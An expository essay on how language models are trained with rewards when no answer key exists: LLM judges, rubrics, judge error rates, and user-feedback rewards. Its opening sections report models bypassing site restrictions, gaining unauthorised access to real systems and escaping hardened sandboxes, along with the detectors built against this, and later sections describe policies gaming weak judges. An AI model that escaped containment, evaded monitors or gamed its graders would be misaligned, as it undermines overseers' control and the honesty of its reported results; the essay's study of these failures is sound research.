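*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study of learning across 96 robots, uses an adapted version of this approach as a baseline. It labels only the top 30% of moments as good, a cutoff that is another choice not determined by the measurements.

### Why developers ration contact with the real world

DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned from over five million scored answers. A single robot would need about 32 years to try folding a shirt that many times, at 200 seconds per attempt. A fleet of robots could share the work, but someone would have to unfold the shirts between attempts.

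Some attempts also can't be undone. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* points out that a wrong command to laboratory equipment can wreck it, waste scarce materials or endanger people, whereas a wrong sentence in a training run does little harm. An agent that learns by trial and error has to make mistakes, and the early ones are often the worst.

The same problem arose on the internet in 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, bypassing a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and using link shorteners to get around the limits of its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. The company says the cases it has found had minimal impact, but it has cut off live web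 access for its internal evaluations (Southern, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, 2026).

Anthropic's August account covers three more serious incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. An outside evaluator's test environment had been left connected to the internet by mistake, although the models had been told that they had no internet access and that the environment was a simulation. Anthropic's preliminary view is that the models may have explained away the signs that the systems were real. Making practice environments more realistic narrows the gap between simulation and reality, but it also makes it easier for a model to mistake a real system for a simulated one.

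Anthropic also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It then added a program that detects escape attempts, which it had modified so that training wouldn't encourage the model to evade detection. Training can encourage evasion if only detected attempts reduce the reward, because the model then earns as much reward by hiding an attempt as by giving it up.

OpenAI cut its frontier training off from the internet. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October 2026, notes that models in development may not have finished their safety training. The company had its strongest models attack the new barriers, and the models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new routes and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes this containment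 as the first layer of safeguards, followed by monitoring inside the company and protections after release. If monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically, and staff can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

An agent that trains offline can't earn a reward by booking a real flight or getting a reply from a real customer. It has to practise on copied websites and simulated people, so errors in either matter more than they would if developers could check what the agent learns against the live web. Developers can still get real results later, from the users of released products or from records of what happened.

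## How can a language model grade work that has no answer key?

A program can check whether an agent saved an expense claim, but no instrument measures whether medical advice is sound or a short story is good. A training run may need millions of scores, too many for people to supply, so developers often have a language model do the grading. This model judge scores work without information about its outcome, such as what happened to a patient who received the advice.

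Developers can tell a language model what to look for in an answer, and it can reason in writing before it gives a score. This avoids fitting a judge to thousands of human choices, as developers do with the reward model in RLHF. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compares the two methods by training Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, on ordinary user requests. On the hard requests in the ArenaHard benchmark, the model scored 22.4 before training and 26.4 after training with the better of two fitted reward models. It scored 32.7 when the judge was another copy of Qwen3-8B with a suitable prompt.

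### Overall scores and comparisons

The simplest judge is a language model that reads a question and one answer and gives a mark from 1 to 10. People only have to write the instruction, so this works for almost any task. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used such a judge as a baseline. The instruction defined 1 as very poor and 10 as excellent and left the rest to the judge.

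Marks out of ten are coarse. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) notes that judges can give many answers the same mark, even when the prompt asks for decimals. The policy learns nothing from such ties. When one answer gets an 8 and fifteen others get a 7, GRPO favours the 8 as strongly as it would favour the only correct answer among sixteen to a mathematics problem, even if the judge would have given that answer a 7 on a second reading.

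A judge can also compare two answers and pick the better one. This suits jokes, stories and conversation, where a mark out of ten means little. It is also enough for GRPO, which uses only the differences between scores within a group. But comparisons take more computing than scoring each answer separately. In *RLLM*, Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues have the judge read every pair in both orders, to offset any preference for one position, and then average each answer's scores. For sixteen answers, that takes 240 judgements instead of 16. Comparing fifteen of the answers only with the sixteenth reduces this to 30. Neither method shows whether the best answer is good, so developers need a separate test to track progress.

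### Giving the judge a reference answer

A judge can grade an answer better when it is also given a good answer to the same question. Someone has to supply this reference answer for every question, but the policy's answer doesn't have to match it word for word. The method suits tasks whose good answers resemble one another, such as diagnosis or summarization.

A language model can also help grade mathematics answers that have a key, because a rule-based program often can't tell that two differently written formulas are equal. Whitehouse and colleagues trained a small model on problems whose answers are hard to match this way. It averaged 35.7% on five mathematics benchmarks when a program supplied the reward, and 43.2% when the reward came from a larger model they had trained as a judge. On problems with easily matched answers, the scores were closer, at 39.6% with the program and 40.9% with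 the judge.

*References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) first tested how well eleven open models judge answers to open-ended requests, using pairs of answers that people had already compared. The models agreed with people 72.3% of the time with a basic prompt, and 79.1% of the time when given a reference answer from GPT-4o and detailed instructions for using it. Older prompts that included the reference but gave little guidance reached at most 74.8%.

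Shi and colleagues then used references to train small models, including Llama-3-8B. The model first learned to imitate reference answers to 60,000 requests, which DeepSeek-V3 had written for about $40 in total. It then wrote five answers to each request and compared every pair of them, using the reference as a guide. Training then raised the probability of the best answer relative to the worst. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, imitation alone raised the score from 25.0 to 53.9. Further training on the model's own judgments raised it to 67.5 when the model judged without references and 73.1 when it judged with them. References therefore made the judging more useful, but most of the improvement came from imitating a stronger model. When the process was repeated with references from the weaker GPT-4o-mini, the final score was only 44.4.

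A reference can also limit what a policy learns. In this study, the judge's instructions were to discourage content that went beyond the reference. That is a sensible precaution against padding, but it also penalises good ideas that the reference's author didn't have. References do seem to make a judge somewhat harder to game. In *Echo-N1* (2025), a study of empathetic conversation, scoring against a reference delayed reward hacking from about 3,000 training samples to about 4,000.

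### Checking a rubric one criterion at a time

A rubric replaces the question of how good an answer is with several smaller questions. In the most finely divided kind, which Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, call atomic, the judge decides only whether the answer meets each criterion, and never how well. Suppose a parent asks about a two-month-old baby with a fever, and a doctor writes this rubric:

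- 5 points if the answer tells the parent to get urgent medical care
- 3 points if it asks about other symptoms
- 2 points if it uses plain language
- −4 points if it recommends aspirin

The judge answers yes or no for each criterion, often in separate calls so that a good impression on one doesn't influence the next. A program then adds up the points. Grading sixteen answers on four criteria takes 64 judgements. People, or a model acting for them, have to write a new rubric for each question. This makes most sense for expert work, where a good answer has several parts that a specialist can name in advance.

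The best-known scoring scheme of this kind is HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark of 5,000 health conversations for which physicians wrote about 48,000 criteria, each worth between −10 and +10 points. GPT-4.1 judges whether a response meets each criterion. According to *Health-SCORE* (2026), the benchmark's developers compared GPT-4.1 with physicians on 60,896 examples. In five of seven themes, it agreed with physicians at least as well as the average physician did, and it ranked above the bottom third of physicians in all seven.

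HealthBench divides by the positive points only:

score = (points earned − penalties incurred) / all positive points

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give credit for each fault avoided and divide by all the points, including the penalties:

score = (points earned + penalties avoided) / (all positive points + all penalties)

An answer that tells the parent in plain language to go to urgent care, but doesn't ask about other symptoms, meets the first and third criteria. The two formulas score it as follows.

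| Answer | HealthBench | Mahmoud and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Meets the first and third criteria, no aspirin | (5 + 2) / 10 = 7/10 | (5 + 2 + 4) / 14 = 11/14 |
| Meets the first and third criteria, recommends aspirin | (5 + 2 − 4) / 10 = 3/10 | (5 + 2) / 14 = 7/14 |
| Blank page | 0/10 | 4/14 |

Under GRPO, the two formulas have exactly the same effect, although the second looks more lenient because it gives even a blank page 4/14. For any one question, each formula adds a constant to the same net points and divides by another constant, which leaves the advantages unchanged. The choice matters mainly when comparing average scores between studies.

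Rounding negative scores up to zero affects training. An answer that does nothing but recommend aspirin in plain language scores −2 points. If that score becomes 0, the answer earns the same reward as a blank page, and the policy can't learn that it is worse. Descriptions of HealthBench differ on this step. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) applies the floor to each answer, while *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) applies it only to the average over all conversations, which would leave the individual scores usable as rewards.

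### What training with rubrics has achieved

Gunjal and colleagues ran the main early test of rubrics as a training reward. They collected about 20,000 questions in medicine and 20,000 in science, each with a reference answer, and had OpenAI models turn each reference into a rubric averaging seven or eight criteria. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote sixteen answers to each question. GPT-4o-mini judged them against the rubric, and GRPO updated the policy. Two baselines used the same policy and judge without a rubric. In one, the judge gave each answer a single overall mark, and in the other it compared the answer with the reference before marking it.

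The best way of using rubrics improved results over the single overall mark by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. These gains are relative, so a 31% gain would raise a score of 20% to about 26%. Rubrics also did slightly but consistently better than the judge with a reference answer.

In the best version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one mark from 1 to 10, instead of using the weighted sum. A rubric from the medical data suggests why that might work better. It is for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150, because correcting the acidity too quickly can cause harm. An answer that applied the formula, used the patient's data correctly and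 recommended all 780 would fail the criterion on the dose but still collect 1.7 of the 5.3 available points under the weights used in training. A judge that gives one mark can mark the answer low because of the dose alone.

The exact weights seem to matter less than one might expect. In a smaller experiment on HealthBench questions, a policy scored 37.2% after training with complete rubrics, 38.8% when the rubrics lacked importance labels, and 37.2% when they lacked criteria for faults. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%. A fixed list of general criteria, such as being correct and concise, also did worse than rubrics written for each question.

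In another experiment, Gunjal and colleagues separated the rubric's contribution from the reference answer's. They trained on about 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested on 1,000 others.

| | Judge gives a mark without a rubric | Judge gives a mark after reading a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| No reference answer | 23.9% | 32.0% |
| Reference answer available | 31.7% | 35.9% |

In the bottom right cell, a model used the reference to write the rubric. A reference or a rubric alone added about eight points, and the two together added twelve. The top right cell is the most surprising because a model wrote those rubrics from the question alone, so listing the criteria in advance evidently helps a judge even without an expert's answer. Rubrics written by physicians did about as well as the best model-written ones, at 34.8%.

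### A training run with $12 of judging

Rao and Callison-Burch ran a small experiment with 402 prompts, keeping 81 of them for validation. Each prompt had detailed instructions and about seven criteria written by experts. They trained a Qwen3 model with four billion parameters, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash checked its answers against the criteria. The model trained for 50 steps and wrote eight answers to each of 32 prompts per step, for a total of 12,800 scored answers. The judging cost about $12, or a tenth of a cent per answer. At that price, scoring the five million answers in R1-Zero's training would have cost about $5,000.

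The average validation score rose from 0.756 to 0.795, and the number of perfect answers from 21 to 30 out of 81. The answers also became a third shorter, so the gains didn't come just from padding them to cover every criterion. Style and format improved most, while some criteria about content and facts remained unmet.

The gain is probably somewhat smaller than it looks. Rao and Callison-Burch tested ten versions of the policy during training and reported the best one's result on the same 81 prompts they had used to choose it. They also had the original and trained models write new answers for a second judge, GPT-5.4-mini. With that judge, the gain was 0.023 instead of 0.039, and a gain of 0.023 could easily be chance.

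### When the same judge sets the reward and the test

Few studies include even that check. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training reward and graded the HealthBench answers. If GPT-4o-mini gives credit for vague statements that only touch on a criterion, the policy learns to write them and its HealthBench score rises. The 7% gain on GPQA-Diamond is better evidence because that test has an answer key, but it is much smaller than the HealthBench gain and tells us little about long medical answers.

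Later work often has the same weakness, using the same model or a related one for both training rewards and testing. *Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning* (2026) used GPT-5.4 Mini to judge both the training answers and an outside test of 220 professional tasks. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) used GPT-4.1-mini for the rewards and the larger GPT-4.1 to mark the tests. *Rubricon* (2026), which presents a system that generates rubrics, used generated criteria for training and physician-written criteria for testing, but the same model checked both. New criteria can expose a policy that has learned only to satisfy the old ones, but they don't help if the policy has learned what the judge overlooks.

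Mahmoud and colleagues used a better design, with one model as the judge that supplied rewards during training. A panel of three stronger models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which played no part in training, graded the results. When the training judge was weak, the panel's grades showed much less improvement than the judge's own. The size of this gap depends on what kinds of mistakes the training judge makes and how often.

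### What developers report about their own models

Several Chinese laboratories describe rewards of this kind in their reports. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists three for the general part of the training. Rules check things such as format, an earlier Qwen model scores answers against a reference, and a reward model trained on human preferences scores answers to questions that have no reference. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) also finds rubric-like criteria in the reports on Kimi K2 and GLM-5. The GLM-5 criteria include creativity and consistency over long dialogues. The survey notes that developers often document such practices only in part, which makes it hard to tell how much these rewards contribute to the finished models.

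According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), a separately trained reward model scored creative writing and other work without a definite answer. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek stopped using reward models that return only a number. Instead, it prepares training data with rubrics for tasks that are hard to verify, and the policy itself acts as the judge. Reinforcement learning trains the model to judge as well as to answer, and DeepSeek reports that this takes only a small, varied set of human annotations. Because the same model does both, its judging can improve along with its answers, but a false belief that leads to a bad answer can also lead the model to approve it.

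## How much error can a judge make before training goes wrong?

A judge can make many random mistakes without ruining a training run, but far fewer can ruin it if they follow a pattern that the policy can learn to reproduce. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is good or bad. The probability of a systematic error also depends on some other feature of the question or answer. For example, a judge might pass any answer that contains a certain word.

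### Random errors

Suppose a judge gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. It passes a share *a* of bad answers and fails a share *b* of good ones, independently of anything else. A bad answer then earns *a* on average and a good one earns 1 − *b*, so the gap between them is:

reward gap = (1 − b) − a = 1 − a − b

Suppose a judge gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0, and that it accepts a bad answer with probability *a* and rejects a good one with probability *b*. The gap between the average rewards for good and bad answers is then 1 − *a* − *b*. A perfect judge gives a gap of 1. If *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.1, good answers average 0.9 and bad ones 0.2, so the gap is 0.7. The policy still moves towards good answers, but more slowly. If *a* and *b* add up to 1, as they do when the judge tosses a coin, the gap is zero and the policy can't learn from the reward which answers are good. If they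 add up to more than 1, bad answers earn more on average and training makes the policy worse.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the scores. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) show that the gap between the average advantages of good and bad answers is then (1 − a − b) divided by that standard deviation. The table uses this formula for large groups of answers, with the same error rates of 0.2 and 0.1.

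| Good answers in the group | Advantage gap, perfect judge | Advantage gap, noisy judge | Signal that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.41 | 70% |
| 10% | 3.33 | 1.58 | 47% |
| 2% | 7.14 | 1.71 | 24% |

The same judge therefore does more harm on hard tasks. When only 10% of answers are good, the good answers it passes make up 9% of the group and the bad ones it passes make up 18%, so two thirds of the rewarded answers are wrong. A judge with the two error rates swapped, rejecting 20% of good answers and passing 10% of bad ones, would keep 56% of the signal instead of 47%, because passing bad answers does more harm when most answers are bad.

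Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by adding random errors to the rewards of a small model learning to write Python. Its accuracy rose when the reward gap was positive and fell when it was negative. Their theory also predicts that noise affects the speed of learning but not its end result. Real training runs are finite, though, so slower learning can still leave the model less accurate when training stops. *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), reports that the model reached 20.8% accuracy with clean rewards. With a reward gap of 0.3, it reached 16.0% when most errors were wrong rejections and 14.6% when most were wrong passes.

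Other experiments found that training can tolerate more error. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports the best unit-test score a model reached under different rates of random error. The score was 0.892 when the checker wrongly passed 5% of bad programs and wrongly failed 5% of good ones, 0.869 when both rates were 30%, and 0.781 when both were 50%. A checker with both rates at 50% gives no information about whether a program works, so much of the score must come from something other than its verdicts. The scores are also peaks, mostly from single runs, which makes the noisier settings look better than they are.

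Tolerance for judge error varies a lot between models. Gupta and Joshi describe a test in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on a mathematics benchmark when rewards were flipped on 40% of the questions, compared with 76% without flips. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when rewards were flipped on 30% of the questions, although the formula still gives a gap of 0.4 at that rate. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and some Qwen models improve at mathematics even with random rewards. Findings that training tolerates noise may therefore partly reflect the use of Qwen models.

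### Errors that the policy can learn to cause

Egashira and colleagues trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check the answers exactly, so the researchers could add faults to the checker and still measure true accuracy. With no faults added, training raised accuracy from about 20% to 90%.

Wrong rejections mostly delayed learning, even when they were systematic. In an extreme case, the checker rejected every answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo repeated English words until the language detector misclassified its answer. Both models then learned arithmetic.

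Wrong passes were more dangerous. When the checker passed any answer containing "Certainly", the model learned to open with that word and then solve the problem as usual. Soon almost every answer earned full reward, so the reward gave no signal for further improvement. When the word was "python", the model wrote what looked like Python code, followed by an invented output. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% with an exact checker.

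The effect of rewarding a particular phrase depends on the quality of the answers that tend to contain it. Egashira and colleagues measured the true advantage of those answers before training. When the phrase was common, rewarding it usually led to collapse if the answers were worse than average, whereas accuracy merely stopped rising if they were better. A rare phrase that appeared in bad answers tended to disappear before the policy could exploit it.

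The overall error rate didn't predict the outcome. In one test, the checker accepted wrong sums slightly above or below the right answer, and learning stalled. When it accepted only those on one side, it made fewer errors but final accuracy was worse, especially for OLMo, probably because the reward now pushed every estimate in the same direction.

Ordinary model judges have weaknesses like these without anyone planting them. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a judge tended to approve answers with stock openings. A policy trained against that judge ended up producing only the words "Thought Process:" in 94% of its outputs.

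### What a policy learns from a weak rubric judge

Such outputs are easy to spot, but a policy can also exploit a judge with answers that look respectable. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions with rubrics. They used GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge in some runs and the open model GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one in others. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the results.

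GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of criteria when grading the untrained model's medical answers. It wrongly credited 10.3% and wrongly denied 6.8%. These are shares of all verdicts, so they need converting before they can be used in the formula. If the panel accepted 30% of the criteria, for example, *a* would be 10.3/70, or 15%, and *b* would be 6.8/30, or 23%. The reward gap would then be about 0.6 for GPT-4o-mini and, by the same calculation, about 0.8 for GPT-OSS-120B. If the errors were random, the weaker judge would only slow the policy's learning.

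The policy increasingly learned to exploit the weak judge. Every 25 steps, the researchers measured what share of the criteria newly credited by the training judge all three panel members rejected. In medicine, this share rose from 39% to 65% under the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, but stayed between 15% and 21% under the strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. In science, it rose from 63% to 75% under the weak judge and stayed between 19% and 28% under the strong one. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak judge in medicine at a similar rate.

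The mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. In the first, the judge marked a criterion with several parts as met when the answer covered only some of them. If a criterion requires an answer to recommend urgent care and explain why, the recommendation alone might earn the points. In the second, the judge gave credit for things the answer only implied, and in the third, for a related but different point. GPT-OSS-120B made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions, but about a seventh as many.

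When the policy was trained with the weak judge, its score on HealthBench, which uses rubrics written by physicians, peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps. By step 450 it had fallen to 0.277, while the weak judge's own scores kept rising. With the strong judge, the policy's HealthBench score ended at 0.316. A score that keeps rising after true quality has started to fall is a sign of over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton first plotted such curves systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), for reward models fitted to preferences.

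### A better judge can't repair an incomplete rubric

Even the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B got worse in ways that its rubrics didn't cover. The panel of three models preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when it judged without them.

On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model's answers gained about one point for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.1 for relevance and 2.9 for conciseness. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest this happened because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while under 9% rewarded avoiding errors and other faults. It is easier to list what a good answer should mention than every way it could mislead. Trained on these rubrics, the policy wrote longer answers with more claims, including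 more false ones.

A better judge still helped, since overall quality fell less than half as much with GPT-OSS-120B as with GPT-4o-mini. But a more accurate judge can't make up for a criterion missing from the rubric. The HealthBench gains don't establish that the answers improved overall, because HealthBench also scores by rubric, with about three quarters of the weight on things that should be present. The panel's verdicts without rubrics aren't a definitive measure of quality either, but they show that a policy can improve by one reasonable standard and get worse by another. Each configuration also had only one training run.

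### Wrong answers that look right

Mathematics offers a cleaner test because the judge's verdicts can be checked against an answer key. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two very small Qwen models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school word problems. The judge received the problem and the solution but not the correct answer, and the reward it gave depended on how strongly it favoured "Yes" when asked whether the solution was right. The table shows four of the twelve combinations, before training and after 150 steps.

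| Judge | Policy | Correct answers | Answers the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.5B | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.5B | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.5B | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 1.5B | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% |

Average accuracy rose by no more than four points in any of the twelve combinations. To test whether the judges were the cause, Wang repeated the training with rewards based on the true answers. The larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so its earlier lack of progress was due to the judge. The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points, which could be chance, so it may have been unable to learn much from this short training under any reward. Its fall from 33% to 9%, however, still came from training against a bad judge.

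The judges accepted fluent but wrong solutions from the policies. In one, the model correctly worked out that three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures but added these up to 31 instead of 41, and the 7B judge accepted it.

These results also show why measuring a judge once, before training, isn't enough. At a fixed pass mark, the 3B judge passed 27% of the smaller policy's wrong answers at first and 86% later in training. Even if it then passed every correct answer, the reward gap between correct and wrong answers would be only 0.14.

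Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start were generally harder to fool, and within each model family the larger judge was harder to fool. Size alone is a poor guide across families, though. Wang estimates that, for judges with seven or eight billion parameters, training turned 37% of the wrong answers that the Qwen judge could initially reject into ones it accepted, compared with 67% for Llama and 85% for OLMo-2.

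### Why cheap judges can still do well

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) report a much more encouraging result in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 models with up to eight billion parameters on medical, legal and financial questions with expert rubrics, using a range of judges. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 graded the trained models.

Using Google's cheap open model Gemma 4 26B as the judge gave final scores that averaged 1 point below those from the best judge in each comparison. Choosing the cheapest judge with acceptable accuracy gave scores within about 3 points of the best on average, but 6.2 points below on the full HealthBench test, where it captured less than half of the possible improvement. Grading a thousand HealthBench answers cost about $133 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 45 cents with Gemma 4 26B. The researchers identified these cheap judges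 after seeing the results, so someone starting a new project would still have to find a good one.

Agreement with the three reference models helped identify bad judges but didn't reliably rank the others. LFM2 24B scored 0.54 on hard HealthBench questions, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and the smallest policy finished well below its starting point after training with LFM2 as its judge. Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B both scored about 0.76. Training with Gemma as the judge produced one of the best policies, but the policy trained with Qwen3 8B finished worse than it started.

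One reason is that agreement scores count every criterion equally, whereas GRPO compares answers to the same question by their weighted totals. A judge that is too generous to every answer may still rank them correctly, even if it agrees poorly with the references. But if it is too generous only to long answers, it may train the policy to pad its answers despite agreeing well with the references. The agreement scores also come from a fixed set of answers, while the policy keeps producing new ones during training.

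How developers extract a judge's verdict also affects training. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that judged poorly when it had to write "yes" or "no". They instead trained a simple classifier on GPT-4o's verdicts to read the Qwen3 model's verdict from its internal activations. Training with this judge raised a policy's rubric score from 0.232 to 0.643. With an eight-billion-parameter judge that wrote its verdicts, the score reached only 0.594, and judging took more than ten times as long.

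The findings of Plesner and colleagues conflict less with the failures than they seem to. In the medical runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the weak judge's best HealthBench score was also within 3 points of the strong judge's. The two studies partly differ in what they looked for. Plesner and colleagues graded the finished models by rubric and didn't specifically test for exploitation, so they could have missed the decline the panel saw when it judged without the rubrics.

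The tasks also differ, since a judge with a rubric looks for specific things in the answer, whereas Wang's judges had to find an arithmetic slip in a fluent solution without knowing the result. Most of Wang's judges were also far smaller than the ones that did well with rubrics. Together the experiments suggest that a very weak judge can do real harm, and that among judges above some level of competence, the choice depends more on the kinds of errors they make than on how many.

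Small differences also call for caution because Plesner and colleagues and Mahmoud and colleagues both used language models as references, and these may share the training judge's blind spots. Mahmoud and colleagues checked their panel against human experts and found good but far from perfect agreement. Plesner and colleagues had two people review only 50 of Opus's verdicts, and the reviewers found no errors.

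### Remedies that researchers have tested

The simplest remedy is to stop training before the policy gets worse. It is hard to know when to stop, because the training judge's scores may keep rising as the policy gets worse, and a panel of expensive models is often unaffordable. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that needs no second judge. They give the policy the rubric and have it write answers, then calculate how much less probable those answers are when the policy isn't given the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric without being shown it. In every run, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. However, the method measures how well the policy has absorbed the rubric, so it can't detect that the rubric is incomplete.

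Another idea is to combine several judges. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) found in *Judging the Judges* that averaging two judges' marks didn't help. A policy trained with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 0.296 on HealthBench, one trained with DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 0.338, and one trained with their average scored 0.307. The score rose to 0.347 when the researchers ignored answers on which the judges strongly disagreed. They gave each such answer the average reward of the rest of its group, which made its advantage zero.

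The best version paired DeepSeek-V3.1 with GPT-4o-mini, gave more weight to whichever judge was more certain, and dropped cases where the two disagreed. It scored 0.364, compared with 0.339 for the best single judge. The gain on science questions was too small to distinguish from chance.

The medical gain may be fragile as well. In a smaller test, ignoring the 5% of answers with the most disagreement gave a score of 0.330, ignoring 2% gave 0.273, and ignoring none gave 0.314. It is hard to see why ignoring 2% would do so much worse than ignoring none or 5%, and some of the differences may come from variation between training runs. Combining judges also can't correct mistakes they share. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models used as judges provided only about as much information as two independent judges.

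The reward can also reflect how uncertain the judge is. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) used a judge that returns the probability that an answer is correct. They calibrated it on 1,024 labelled examples so that about 80% of the answers it scores 0.8 should be correct. They also used a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Two answers that score 0.52 and 0.48 then get advantages of +0.02 and −0.02 instead of +1 and −1, so the policy learns little when the judge is close to guessing.

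Their 1.7-billion-parameter policy improved from 72.2% to 76.8% on a mathematics benchmark without access to the correct answers. Training with the answer key gave 76.9%, and random rewards raised the score by only 0.65 points. This shows that a judge without an answer key can work, at least for 100 steps and when it is far stronger than most of Wang's judges. The researchers' employer built the judge, and they found only partial support for the claim that it trains a better policy than an ordinary judge based on the same model.

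The calibration also failed on hard problems. When the policy practised on problems that it mostly got wrong at first, the judge gave its answers an average 28% probability of being correct, but only 17% were. Wrong passes do the most damage on hard problems, as the earlier arithmetic shows. This kind of calibration also changes how far apart the scores are but not their order, so a judge that scores a wrong answer above a correct one will still do so afterwards.

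If an exact check is available but takes too many resources to run at every step, developers can use it occasionally. Egashira and colleagues replaced their faulty checker with an exact one on every tenth training step. This restored most of the lost accuracy when learning had stalled, but the "python" fault required an exact check on every second step. Even then, the policy usually learned to solve the problem while still producing the phrase that fooled the faulty checker.

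Finally, developers can train the judge to resist known tricks. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that retrained a judge to resist short strings of text that had fooled it. The retrained judge prevented all eight collapses that the original had caused. But when the researchers searched for new strings, they found some that made the retrained judges accept 9% to 31% of wrong answers.

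## What do agents learn when users' reactions are the reward?

Users often know whether an answer helped them, which a model judge has no information about. A popular product also collects huge numbers of their reactions at little extra cost.

Some reactions are explicit, such as a thumbs-up or a heart. Others are behaviour, such as keeping an edit, complaining or coming back the next day. Users occasionally report a later benefit too. Such a report is grounded in the answer's consequences, whereas a quick thumbs-up is mostly prejudgement. Behaviour can be either. A programmer who keeps an edit for a week has probably run the code, but one who accepts a suggestion within a second has only glanced at it.

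Reports of later benefit are the best evidence of the three, and the scarcest. The companies discussed below trained on clicks and behaviour.

### Turning a keystroke into a reward

Cursor makes a code editor whose Tab model predicts the programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion. The user accepts it by pressing the Tab key. Bad suggestions are distracting, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how a reward can teach this. In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, then showing it earns on average:

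expected reward = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance therefore gains 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. To maximise the reward, the policy has to make no suggestion whenever the chance of acceptance is below 25%. The developers chose that threshold and could move it by changing the rewards.

The model that Cursor trained with a more complicated version of this reward made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore stayed roughly the same (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01).

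### A new model every five hours

Cursor's Composer does larger jobs, reading files, running commands and editing code while the programmer supervises. Developers train such agents mainly in simulated coding environments, but Jackson, Trapani and colleagues point out in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Cursor, March 2026) that the computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. Their solution is to train on real use.

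Each cycle starts with billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version of Composer. Software in the editor and on Cursor's servers converts users' responses into rewards, and training adjusts all the model's weights. Cursor then runs the new version on a set of tests, including its own benchmark, and releases it if it isn't noticeably worse than the current one. The whole cycle takes about five hours.

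The speed keeps the training data on-policy, or nearly so, meaning the attempts come from the model version that the rewards will update. With older data, training is more likely to push a habit past the point where it helps. Jackson and colleagues say that even with fresh data, the reward is so noisy that progress requires large batches.

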